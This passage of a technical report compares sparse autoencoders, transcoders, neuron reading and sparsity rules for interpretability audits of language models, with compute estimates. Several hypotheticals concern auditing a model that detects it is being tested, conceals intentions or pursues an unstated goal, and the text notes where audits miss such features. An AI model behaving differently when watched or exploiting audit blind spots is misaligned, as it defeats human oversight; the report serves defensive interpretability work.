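Reconstruction got slightly worse. On all three models, the share of variance left unexplained rose by about 0.015, and the added loss rose by about 0.6% of the model's original loss. Ghilardi and colleagues compared this with two other ways to use the same compute. One divided the layers into groups of nearly equal size without measuring any distances. The other trained a dictionary for every layer but made each one narrower, about two-fifths of the normal width for Pythia-1B. Each cell below gives the unexplained variance, followed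 by the added loss as a percentage of the original loss.

| Method, at equal compute | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by distance | 0.108, 6.01% | 0.138, 5.94% | 0.182, 6.43% |
| Evenly sized groups | 0.114, 5.40% | 0.145, 6.01% | 0.189, 6.63% |
| Narrower dictionaries at every layer | 0.115, 7.37% | 0.146, 7.10% | 0.188, 8.10% |

Grouping layers by distance gave the best result in every comparison but one. On Pythia-160M, evenly sized groups added less to the loss. Sharing a wide dictionary mattered more than how the layers were grouped. It lowered added loss by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points compared with training narrow dictionaries, while on the two larger models, grouping by distance lowered it by only 0.07 and 0.20 points compared with even groups.

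### Whether the distance rule suits newer models

Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models with up to a billion parameters and left Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral to future work. No one appears to have published a test of the 0.2 threshold on these four families or on any larger model.

The 0.2 threshold may well need to change, because the distance formula does not subtract the average activation first. Suppose activations at two layers share a constant component of length 20, and their remaining components each have length 5 and are at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is 400 / 425 = 0.94, which gives a distance of 0.11. The rule would let these layers share a dictionary even though everything that varies with the text is different. Some newer models have a few very large components, as the pruning results for Gemma 3 1B suggested. Subtracting each layer's average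 and removing outlier tokens before measuring distances should help, but 0.2 would then no longer be the right threshold.

Measuring the distances on Llama-3.1 8B would take about six minutes of GPU time. A team could then train one group's dictionary and one ordinary dictionary from the same group, and compare the two before starting the full run.

### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a single dictionary, the multi-layer SAE, on the residual stream at every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. On Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, it reconstructed activations about as well as dictionaries of the same width trained on single layers.

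This seems to conflict with Group-SAE, where a single dictionary for all layers gave the worst reconstruction of any grouping. The results probably differ because Lawson and colleagues trained more, using every layer's activation for each of a billion tokens, while Ghilardi and colleagues used one layer per token. The multi-layer SAE therefore takes about as much compute as a separate dictionary for every layer. Its main saving is in labeling, because there is only one set of latents to label.

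The shared dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately on newer models. With 32 active latents, it left 8–11% of the variance unexplained on Pythia models, compared with 21% on Gemma 2 2B and 30% on Llama 3.2 3B. Lawson and colleagues did not train single-layer dictionaries on the Gemma and Llama models for comparison, so sharing a dictionary across layers may not be the cause.

On any one token, a latent usually fired at only one layer or a few close together, rather than switching on at one layer and staying on through later ones as they had expected. That layer changed from token to token, so an auditor who reads a single layer could see a latent on one prompt and miss it on the next. The effect may be partly artificial, since a feature that persists but falls just outside the 32 strongest would appear to vanish.

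*ScopeSAE* saves training compute by picking one layer for each token. It scores each layer ℓ by how much its activation, $h_\ell$, contributes to the model's prediction of the next token:

$$s_\ell = \left\langle \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(\text{next token}),\; h_\ell \right\rangle$$

The dictionary trains only on the activation with the highest score. Zeng and colleagues applied this method to layers 3–11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 100 million tokens. They counted 5,319 interpretable latents, compared with 2,916 for a TopK dictionary at layer 11. RouteSAE, an earlier method, trains a small network to pick the layer, but the network picked the same layer for 99.4% of tokens, so RouteSAE behaved much like an ordinary single-layer dictionary.

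Despite the larger count, the method has drawbacks for an audit. Its normalised error was 24%, against 13% for the TopK dictionary. Computing the scores requires a backward pass through the language model, both in training and whenever an auditor uses the dictionary. The method also ignores anything that does not affect the next token when it selects a layer. For example, a model's activations might represent that it is being tested while it writes a routine line of code. If they do so only at a layer the method does not select, the auditor will not see it.

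### Starting from the neighbouring layer's dictionary

A team that wants a separate dictionary for every layer can fully train just one from random weights. It then starts each later layer's dictionary as a copy of the previous layer's and fine-tunes it on the new layer's activations.

Ghilardi and three co-authors tried transferring dictionaries between layers in a 2024 workshop paper, *Accelerating sparse autoencoder training via layer-wise transfer learning in large language models*, a forerunner of Group-SAE. By their summary, dictionaries transferred to both later and earlier layers, but reconstruction got worse as the layers got further apart, and the decline tracked the angular distance between them. They cite this as evidence that layers separated by a small angle can share a dictionary.

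The possible saving depends on how much less training each copy needs. Dictionaries that Chen, Merullo and colleagues mapped from a smaller model took 30–50% less compute to train than dictionaries trained from scratch. If copying from a neighbouring layer saved as much, the total for Llama would fall from 220 GFLOP per token to between 120 and 160. It may save more, since neighbouring layers are more alike than two separate models.

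But the team can lose this saving if it trains the dictionaries one after another without storing activations, because it would have to run the language model again for each layer. Even if every copy needed only half the tokens, the total for Llama would return to about 220. The team could avoid this by training a dictionary at a middle layer, copying it to all the others, and fine-tuning them together in a single pass, although the most distant layers would start from a poor fit.

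Copying also does nothing to reduce the number of latents, and the auditor still has to check each old label at the new layer.

### What an audit can lose

When dictionaries are trained at only a few layers, a feature that exists only at an untrained layer has no latent. Grouping covers every layer but can make a rare feature harder to learn. Suppose a feature occurs once per million tokens and exists at only one layer in a group of four. In a billion training tokens, a dictionary for that layer would get about 1,000 examples of the feature, while the group's dictionary would get about 250. Training the group's dictionary on more tokens would make up the difference but reduce the saving.

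Sharing can also give a latent more than one meaning. The same direction might represent the word "secret" at the first layer of a group and an intention to conceal something at the last. One latent would then fire on both, and a label based on passages from all the layers would probably describe only the more common meaning.

Ghilardi and colleagues found that latents usually fire most at one layer and spread to its neighbours, which is somewhat reassuring. Their automated interpretability scores were also nearly the same with and without grouping. However, they scored only 64 random latents from each dictionary of 12,288 to 32,768. If grouping had blurred 1% of a dictionary's latents, a sample of 64 would contain none of them about half the time. The small rise in unexplained variance is also weak evidence, because losing a rare feature hardly changes that average.

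An auditor can guard against blurring by recording the layer at which each passage made the latent fire, and labelling the layers separately if their passages differ. If a team has the compute to train more than a few dictionaries, it is probably safest to use groups for coverage and add an ordinary dictionary at the layer where probes for known concerns work best. In the Llama example, that extra dictionary would add 6.4 GFLOP per token, about 3% of the compute needed for dictionaries at every layer.

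## Choosing between autoencoders and skip transcoders

After choosing layers, a team has to decide what each dictionary should predict. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it reads. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts its output, so its latents describe what the block computes. Training a transcoder takes about as much compute as training an autoencoder of the same width, so any saving has to come from more useful latents.

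### What a transcoder learns

An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get its neurons' activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get its output. In Llama-3.1 8B, the input and output have 4,096 numbers each and the block has 14,336 neurons. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it usually has more hidden units, and only a few of them are active on each token.

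Suppose a block outputs a direction for "Austin" whenever its input contains both "Texas" and "capital city". An autoencoder trained on the block's output can learn a latent for Austin, but its encoder only has to detect Austin in that output. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, so its Austin latent has to detect "Texas" and "capital city". An auditor can then use the latent to identify both the trigger and the effect.

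In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and readable as autoencoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result for an image generator.

### The linear path

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output and called the result a skip transcoder:

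$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here x is the MLP's input, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output, and TopK keeps the k strongest latents. $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the average output, so before training the skip transcoder predicts that average for every token.

With k = 32, the sparse part can write in only 32 directions on any one token, while the real block responds to its input in far more. Suppose part of the block's computation is to halve each of its 4,096 inputs. Thirty-two latents cannot do this, but a matrix with 0.5 along its diagonal does it exactly. The linear path handles this kind of computation, which leaves the latents for the rest, and it adds no latents to label.

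A transcoder's skip path adds d² parameters to the 2dm in the encoder and decoder, where d is the activation width and m is the number of latents. For Llama, this is 17 million extra parameters, an increase of 1.6% for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 12.5% for one of 16,384. Storing activations also takes twice the disk space it would for an autoencoder, because a transcoder needs both the block's input and its output for every token.

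### How skip transcoders compare with autoencoders

Paulo and colleagues trained autoencoders, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the same MLP blocks, with 8 billion tokens per dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the blocks' outputs. The table gives the fuzzing score of the latents' labels (guessing scores 50%) and the added loss as a percentage of the model's original loss. Each cell lists autoencoder / plain transcoder / skip transcoder, and a dash marks a missing result.

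| Model | Width | k | Fuzzing score (%) | Added loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

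Skip transcoders scored 4 to 15 points higher than autoencoders and added 12% to 67% less loss. Plain transcoders were nearly as readable as skip transcoders but added more loss than autoencoders did, so the linear path accounts for the skip transcoders' lower loss.

The gap in added loss on Gemma probably overstates the advantage of skip transcoders. At the four Gemma layers that Paulo and colleagues examined, their autoencoders explained 17–22% of the variance, against 67–82% for skip transcoders. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured 70% for Google DeepMind's published autoencoder, which has an eighth as many latents, on the MLP output at layer 13 of the same model. The published autoencoder may let more latents fire, but a gap that large suggests that Paulo and colleagues' autoencoder was poorly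 trained.

Sparse probing results were less clear. Skip transcoders did better at five of six Pythia-160M layers and at four of the seven Llama layers with scores for both designs. Despite their poor reconstructions, autoencoders did better by 1 to 4 points at all three Gemma layers with scores for both. The feature-absorption scores, where lower is better, were too noisy to show which design was better. The autoencoder scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52 at one Llama layer, but they scored 83 and 36 at another.

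A test with known answers favours transcoders more strongly. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can fire on a token. Most of those neurons are easy to interpret, so the test treats them as the features a dictionary should find. At one layer, the directions a plain transcoder found matched the neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for an autoencoder. The transcoder also scored higher with other sparsity rules. But the model was trained on children's stories, and the test gives a dictionary credit only for finding neurons, not for finding features spread over many neurons or brought in by attention.

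A good label may also apply only when a latent fires strongly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a skip-transcoder latent that fires most strongly on the documentation of Python code and most weakly on unrelated text. Autoencoders have the same problem, and Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoder labels lose accuracy faster than skip-transcoder labels as activations weaken. With either design, an auditor should not infer much from a weak activation.

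### Where a saving could come from

Paulo and colleagues note that changing what a dictionary predicts cannot make training more efficient. A team could still save compute by training a skip transcoder that is narrower than an autoencoder but just as readable and accurate. Halving the width would halve both the training compute and the number of features to label. However, the scores in the table are for dictionaries of equal width, so they do not show how much narrower the skip transcoder could be, and a narrower dictionary would probably lose rare features first.

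A skip transcoder can also do a second job, which is to trace how the model reached an answer. Tracing through an MLP block with autoencoders is hard, as Dunefsky and colleagues explain, because each latent usually involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. With transcoders, the direct effect of latent j on a latent i in a later layer is a simple product, apart from the model's rescaling of activations between layers:

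$$\text{effect of } j \text{ on } i = z_j \,(e_i \cdot d_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is how strongly latent j fires, $d_j$ is the direction it writes, and $e_i$ is the direction latent i reads. The dot product depends only on the two dictionaries. If it is 0.4 and latent j fires with strength 3, latent j adds 1.2 to the input of latent i. Effects that pass through a skip transcoder's linear path are just as easy to compute, because the path is only a matrix.

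Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used published transcoders to trace five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model continued with "an", and latents for "accountant" were already active before it wrote "an". Setting such latents to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", raising them to five times their strength made "an" much more likely. An auditor who suspects that a model is working towards an unstated goal could run the same kind of test with the open-source *circuit-tracer* software, and would not need to train anything if someone has published transcoders for the model.

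The saving applies only if the audit needs to trace connections between latents. A team that only wants a list of latents that fire unexpectedly gains little from it, and a transcoder at a single layer has no latents in other layers to connect to. Covering several layers may also take more compute with transcoders than with residual-stream autoencoders. Dictionaries on neighbouring MLP blocks learn mostly different features, so sharing one dictionary between similar layers is unlikely to work as well.

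### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often build up one feature over several layers, and separate transcoders then need a latent for it at each. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

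Each layer's latents need a separate decoder for every layer they write to. For Llama's 32 layers, that makes 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 decoders instead of 32. With 131,072 latents per layer, training would take about 1,800 GFLOP per token instead of 206, unless the program skips inactive latents. At the rental price assumed earlier, a billion tokens would cost about $3,800 instead of $460.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, reduce this cost and try to allocate active latents better across layers. Ordinary TopK would activate the same number at every layer, although the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct. Their rule pools the latents from all layers and keeps the top 360 for each token, ranked by activation multiplied by the combined length of each latent's decoder vectors.

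The cross-layer transcoders have 32,768 latents per layer and were trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, using 3.2 billion tokens. The replacement score in the table is the share of influence on the model's answer that passes only through latents, not reconstruction errors, averaged over 100 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders usually use JumpReLU, an activation function with learned thresholds.

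| Sparsity rule | L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK, 10 latents at every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | – | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

Sharing the budget across layers improved reconstruction only slightly over ordinary TopK, and most of the gain over JumpReLU came from switching to TopK. Even with the best rule, 38% of the influence passed through errors that an auditor cannot read.

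The new rule also shifted active latents away from the end of the network. Most layers from 10 to 22 got between 12 and 14 active latents per token, while the last layer got fewer than one. Reconstruction improved at 27 layers but worsened by up to 2.2 percentage points at the last nine. These layers are close to the model's output, so an auditor may not want this tradeoff.

On 128 GPUs, training steps ran 2.9 times as fast as in the standard setup. The speedup came from decoding only the active latents and from dividing the decoders differently among the GPUs. The second change alone made training 1.9 times as fast. Ordinary TopK also fixes the number of active latents, so it should allow a similar speedup. Even so, if each timed step covered one of the 8,192-token batches used in training, the full run would take about 4,900 GPU-hours. Most small teams could not afford that, but Neuronpedia's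 *The Residual Stream* lists free cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model.

These transcoders can also misrepresent how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small model whose true steps are known. Suppose a model detects at layer 5 that it is being tested, which triggers caution at layer 12, which changes the answer at layer 20. A latent at layer 5 could write the changed answer directly into layer 20. The predictions would stay the same and fewer latents would fire, which sparsity penalties reward, but an auditor would no longer see the step at layer 12. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

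### Reading the neurons instead

An MLP's own neurons already work like latents. Each neuron reads from one direction and writes to another, and interpreting neurons requires no dictionary training. Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but recent studies suggest that neurons are more useful than previously thought.

Ye and colleagues compared neurons with published dictionaries on SAEBench. They tested both the full set of neurons in a block and only the ten most active on each token. One of the researchers then rated 50 randomly chosen units of each kind without knowing where each came from. The table shows the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with a randomly initialised network as a baseline.

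| Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Readable units out of 50 | 15 | 27 | 14 | 18 | – |

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only a limited advantage. Their results support this for autoencoders, but less so for the transcoder, which had far more readable units. Most of the transcoder's lead came from units that respond to surface patterns such as a particular word. The sparse-probing scores are weak evidence either way, since the random network beat the top ten neurons.

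Neurons work well for tracing how a model produces a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, an explanation about as compact as one built from autoencoder latents. They also traced how the chat version answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons, picked 23 of them by hand, and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

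A reasonably complete explanation still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The experiments also used behaviours with known right answers, which is easier than looking for a behaviour nobody has identified. But the method is cheap. Llama-3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and published descriptions of them already exist for the chat version. Scoring that many labels by fuzzing would cost about $3,100, compared with $28,000 for wide dictionaries at every layer.

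### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add beyond the MLP's own neurons. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with the corresponding directions of that neuron.

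Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, such copies made up 6% of the dictionary but 58% of all firings. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of firings. They were much rarer in early layers. Ye and colleagues had found that only 3% of a transcoder's latents matched a neuron, but they required a similarity of 0.9, looked at a middle layer and did not weight latents by how often they fire.

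Latents that did not copy neurons were less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. With about 260,000 latents per transcoder, roughly 20,400 in one run had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those were copies of neurons. Widening the dictionary to a million latents raised the number of matches only to 22,000. In a similar run, many of the latents that did not copy neurons stayed close to their random starting directions.

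Short training may explain part of this, since these runs used about 490 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and colleagues used. A small team's runs are likely to be just as short, so it may see the same result.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP blocks with only their most active neurons. This changed the language model's predictions less than transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately. The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because it includes a linear correction trained partly to preserve the model's predictions, and the published transcoders got no such tuning. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than the transcoders.

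Neurons matched or beat transcoders at sparse probing with a single unit on all eight models tested. But transcoders did much better on a test of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The passage that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the pair for 76% of the pairs, compared with close to 0% for neurons. The neurons could still classify the test passages almost perfectly, so a probe can score well using a neuron that merely correlates with a concept.

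This is the strongest argument for training a dictionary, because an audit often depends on something rare and specific. But the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had a matching latent for 3% of pairs, while a Matryoshka version had one for 22%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend expanding the width at least fourfold. If that means four latents for every neuron, a Llama transcoder would need about 57,000 latents. They also found that starting the encoder from the neurons' input directions sped up training and left fewer dead latents. This takes almost no extra resources to try, but over 90% of the latents then stayed fairly close to a neuron, so the team might be training latents to find what it could have read directly from the neurons.

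Supporters of transcoders do not seem to have published a reply. Zhuo and colleagues, writing a month later, did not compare their method with neurons.

### What each choice hides from an auditor

| What the auditor reads | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream autoencoder | Anything the running vector carries, including what attention brought in | Which block wrote a feature, and why |
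| Autoencoder on MLP outputs | What the block wrote | What triggered it; attention outputs |
| Skip transcoder | What triggered an MLP computation and what it wrote | Attention outputs; whatever the linear path carries |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Effects that span several layers | Attention outputs; possibly the steps in between |
| MLP neurons | The block's actual units, with no reconstruction error | Attention outputs; concepts spread over many neurons |

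Transcoders don't model attention, which is the largest gap for an auditor who relies on them. Suppose the instructions at the start of a conversation reveal that it is a test, and attention copies this information to the token where the model begins its answer. A residual-stream autoencoder can have a latent for it there. Training doesn't push a transcoder at the same layer to learn one unless the MLP block uses the information. Tracing does not fully close the gap, because Hanna and Ameisen's method holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can follow information that attention moved but cannot explain why attention moved it. A team could train a separate autoencoder on attention outputs, but this adds another dictionary per layer.

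The linear path is a smaller gap, but the auditor still has to remember it. A skip transcoder can reconstruct a block's output very well even when much of that output passes through an unlabeled matrix. Comparing the reconstruction with and without the path would show how much the latents miss.

Residual-stream autoencoders are still the safer choice for a team that can train only a few dictionaries and does not know what it is looking for, because they can represent information that attention brings in. The team can also examine the MLP neurons with almost no extra compute. A skip transcoder is worth training when the team would otherwise train an autoencoder on MLP outputs, or when it needs to trace how the model produced a suspicious answer and no one has published transcoders for that model.

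## Setting sparsity with TopK and BatchTopK

Autoencoders and transcoders need a rule that limits how many latents fire on each token. The rule affects a project's cost mainly by changing how many training runs it takes to get a usable dictionary. It also affects whether each latent stands for one concept or several.

### What the L1 penalty costs

The L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly. A team chooses the penalty weight λ, trains a dictionary, and then measures the resulting L0. If the team wanted an L0 of 64 and got 150, it has to change λ and train again. JumpReLU has the same problem because it also relies on a penalty.

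The sparsity penalty that works for one model is little guide to the penalty another will need. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) reached L0 values near 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but with 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Quadrupling L0 meant dividing the penalty by 5 on GPT-2 Small and by 20 on Gemma 2 2B. Zhuo and colleagues tried a penalty designed to reach a chosen L0, but it weakened as L0 neared the target, so L0 stalled above it.

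In the Llama example, one dictionary of 131,072 latents at layer 16 takes about nine hours to train. Trying five values of λ would take about 46 hours if the team reran the language model for each one, or about 27 if all five dictionaries were trained on the same activations.

The penalty also makes latents fire too weakly, a bias called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues measured it by freezing a trained dictionary, keeping the same latents active on each token, and finding the firing strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For dictionaries trained with the penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the original ones. Using them closed only part of the gap to TopK, so the penalty probably also leads to a worse choice of latents.

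### How TopK works

TopK drops the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly:

1. Subtract the decoder's offset from the activation and multiply by the encoder matrix, which gives one number per latent.
2. Keep the k largest numbers and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining number by its latent's direction, add the results, and add the offset back.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error.

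$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The drawback is that a latent outside the top k has no effect on the error, so training does not adjust it. A latent that starts in a poor direction may therefore never enter the top k or improve.

Gao and colleagues revive such latents with an auxiliary loss. They count a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. On each token, they take the 512 dead latents with the largest encoder values and train them to predict what the live latents missed:

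$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

This adds only about 10% to the compute, because the encoder has already calculated the dead latents' values.

The 10-million-token cutoff can cause a dictionary to lose latents for rare features. If a feature occurs once in 20 million tokens, even a latent that detects it perfectly will usually count as dead before the feature occurs again. The auxiliary loss will then train that latent to reconstruct whatever the dictionary is reconstructing badly at the time. Some of these latents may survive because the loss has a small weight of 1/32, but Gao and colleagues describe one firing per 10 million tokens as, in a sense, the lowest rate their method allows. A team looking for rarer features could raise the cutoff,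 but useless latents would then stay idle for longer.

### How BatchTopK shares latents between tokens

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, although some tokens carry much more information than others. BatchTopK pools the latent values from all n tokens in a training batch and keeps the n × k largest, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token but averages k.

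For example, if a batch has three tokens and k = 2, six values remain. The table lists only the values above zero.

| Token | Latent values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.0, 0.4 | 3.0 |
| "doctor" | 2.5, 1.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.5, 1.8 | 2.5, 1.8 |
| "Chernobyl" | 2.8, 2.2, 1.9, 0.9 | 2.8, 2.2 | 2.8, 2.2, 1.9 |

BatchTopK keeps a third latent on "Chernobyl" and drops a weak one on "the". If the latents' directions are orthogonal and their values are exact, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, which is 4.91 with TopK and 1.46 with BatchTopK.

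An auditor can't use the rule in this form, because whether a latent fires on one token would depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with one fixed threshold θ, the smallest surviving value in a batch, averaged over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the strength of latent j on token i after the selection. In the example batch, the smallest value kept is 1.8. If θ were also 1.8, a new token with values of 2.1, 1.9 and 1.0 would have two active latents, regardless of the surrounding text.

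The threshold can be inaccurate if the team estimates a separate one for each latent. Zhuo and colleagues did this for a version of BatchTopK that also pools values across layers, and the unexplained variance rose from 27.0% in training to 29.0% in use. A latent's threshold came only from batches in which it had fired, and those tended to be the batches in which it fired most strongly. The thresholds were therefore too high, especially for rare latents, which an auditor most needs to keep active. A single threshold avoids this bias because every batch contributes to it.

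### How the rules compare

Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens for each dictionary and setting k to 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. The number of latents it used on a token ranged from one to more than 80. It also beat JumpReLU on every measure on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at all three values of k, but increased the model's loss less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. They did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

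Zhuo and colleagues found a different ranking for cross-layer transcoders, with ordinary TopK first, BatchTopK second and JumpReLU last. BatchTopK was ahead of TopK during training, so the faulty thresholds explain why it finished behind.

A dictionary works best with the type of sparsity rule it was trained with. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, 2025) switched dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B from keeping 64 latents on every token to using one threshold that kept 64 on average. The TopK dictionary's explained variance fell from 85.8% to 85.1%, while the BatchTopK dictionary's rose by 0.1 points. These differences are small, so a team can reasonably choose either rule.

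### Where the savings come from

The most dependable saving comes from doing fewer tuning runs. A team that knows which L0 it wants can get it on the first run, which in the Llama example saves 18 to 37 hours compared with trying five penalty values.

Having fewer dead latents can also save compute. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, 41% of latents were dead with JumpReLU and 3% with TopK. At those rates, a TopK dictionary 61% as wide as a JumpReLU dictionary would have as many live latents. But TopK itself may account for little of this difference. Gao and colleagues periodically reset the dead latents in their ReLU dictionaries, which ended with about as few dead latents as their TopK dictionaries.

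The remaining saving comes from sparse kernels, which skip inactive latents. A training step involves six large multiplications: computing the latents, reconstructing the activation, and computing gradients for the decoder, latents, encoder and offset. Each takes about the same compute when done in full. With 64 of 131,072 latents active, five of the six need almost none, so training could take as little as a sixth of the compute. In the Llama example, compute would fall from 6.4 GFLOP per token to about 1.1.

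Real speedups are smaller, because GPUs handle scattered numbers less efficiently than full matrices. Sparse kernels are also harder to write for BatchTopK than for TopK, because the number of active latents varies between tokens in BatchTopK.

### Why the encoder remains a bottleneck

Sparse kernels cannot skip the multiplication in the encoder's first pass, because TopK needs every latent's value to find the largest ones. For Llama, the program computes 131,072 dot products of 4,096 numbers each for every token and keeps only a few dozen of the results. Storing all the results for a batch of 4,096 tokens takes about 1 gigabyte of memory at two bytes per number.

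Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid most of this work by splitting the dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts. A small router reads the activation, assigns each expert a probability, and sends the activation to the most probable expert i*:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

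$E_{i^*}$ is an ordinary TopK autoencoder without offsets, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset that all the experts share. Multiplying by the probability lets training improve the router, and an extra loss term encourages the router to use the experts equally. With eight experts, each token passes through only an eighth of the latents.

The savings depend on the job. The table combines the earlier estimates for Llama with the theoretical limit for sparse kernels. Its figures are in GFLOP per token and include the compute for running the language model.

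| Job on Llama-3.1 8B | Ordinary training | With sparse kernels | With sparse kernels and eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, width 16,384 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Layer 16, width 131,072 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| All 32 layers, width 131,072 | 220 | 48 | 18 |

When a team trains a dictionary on a single layer with sparse kernels, most of the remaining compute goes to running the language model, so adding experts helps little. Experts help much more when the team trains wide dictionaries at every layer.

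Mudide and colleagues tested the design mostly on GPT-2 Small with about 820 million tokens. At k = 32, Switch autoencoders often matched TopK's error with about a tenth of the compute. With equal compute per token, Switch autoencoders with two, four or eight experts, each with 24,576 latents, reconstructed activations better than a single TopK dictionary of 24,576 latents. However, eight such experts have 196,608 latents in total, and scoring that many labels by fuzzing would cost about $1,300, compared with $170 for the single dictionary.

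Switch autoencoders did worse than TopK autoencoders of the same total width. The gap was small in the residual stream and larger elsewhere. With eight experts, explained variance fell from 96.1% to 95.5% in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, and from 78.2% to 73.3% on the MLP outputs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

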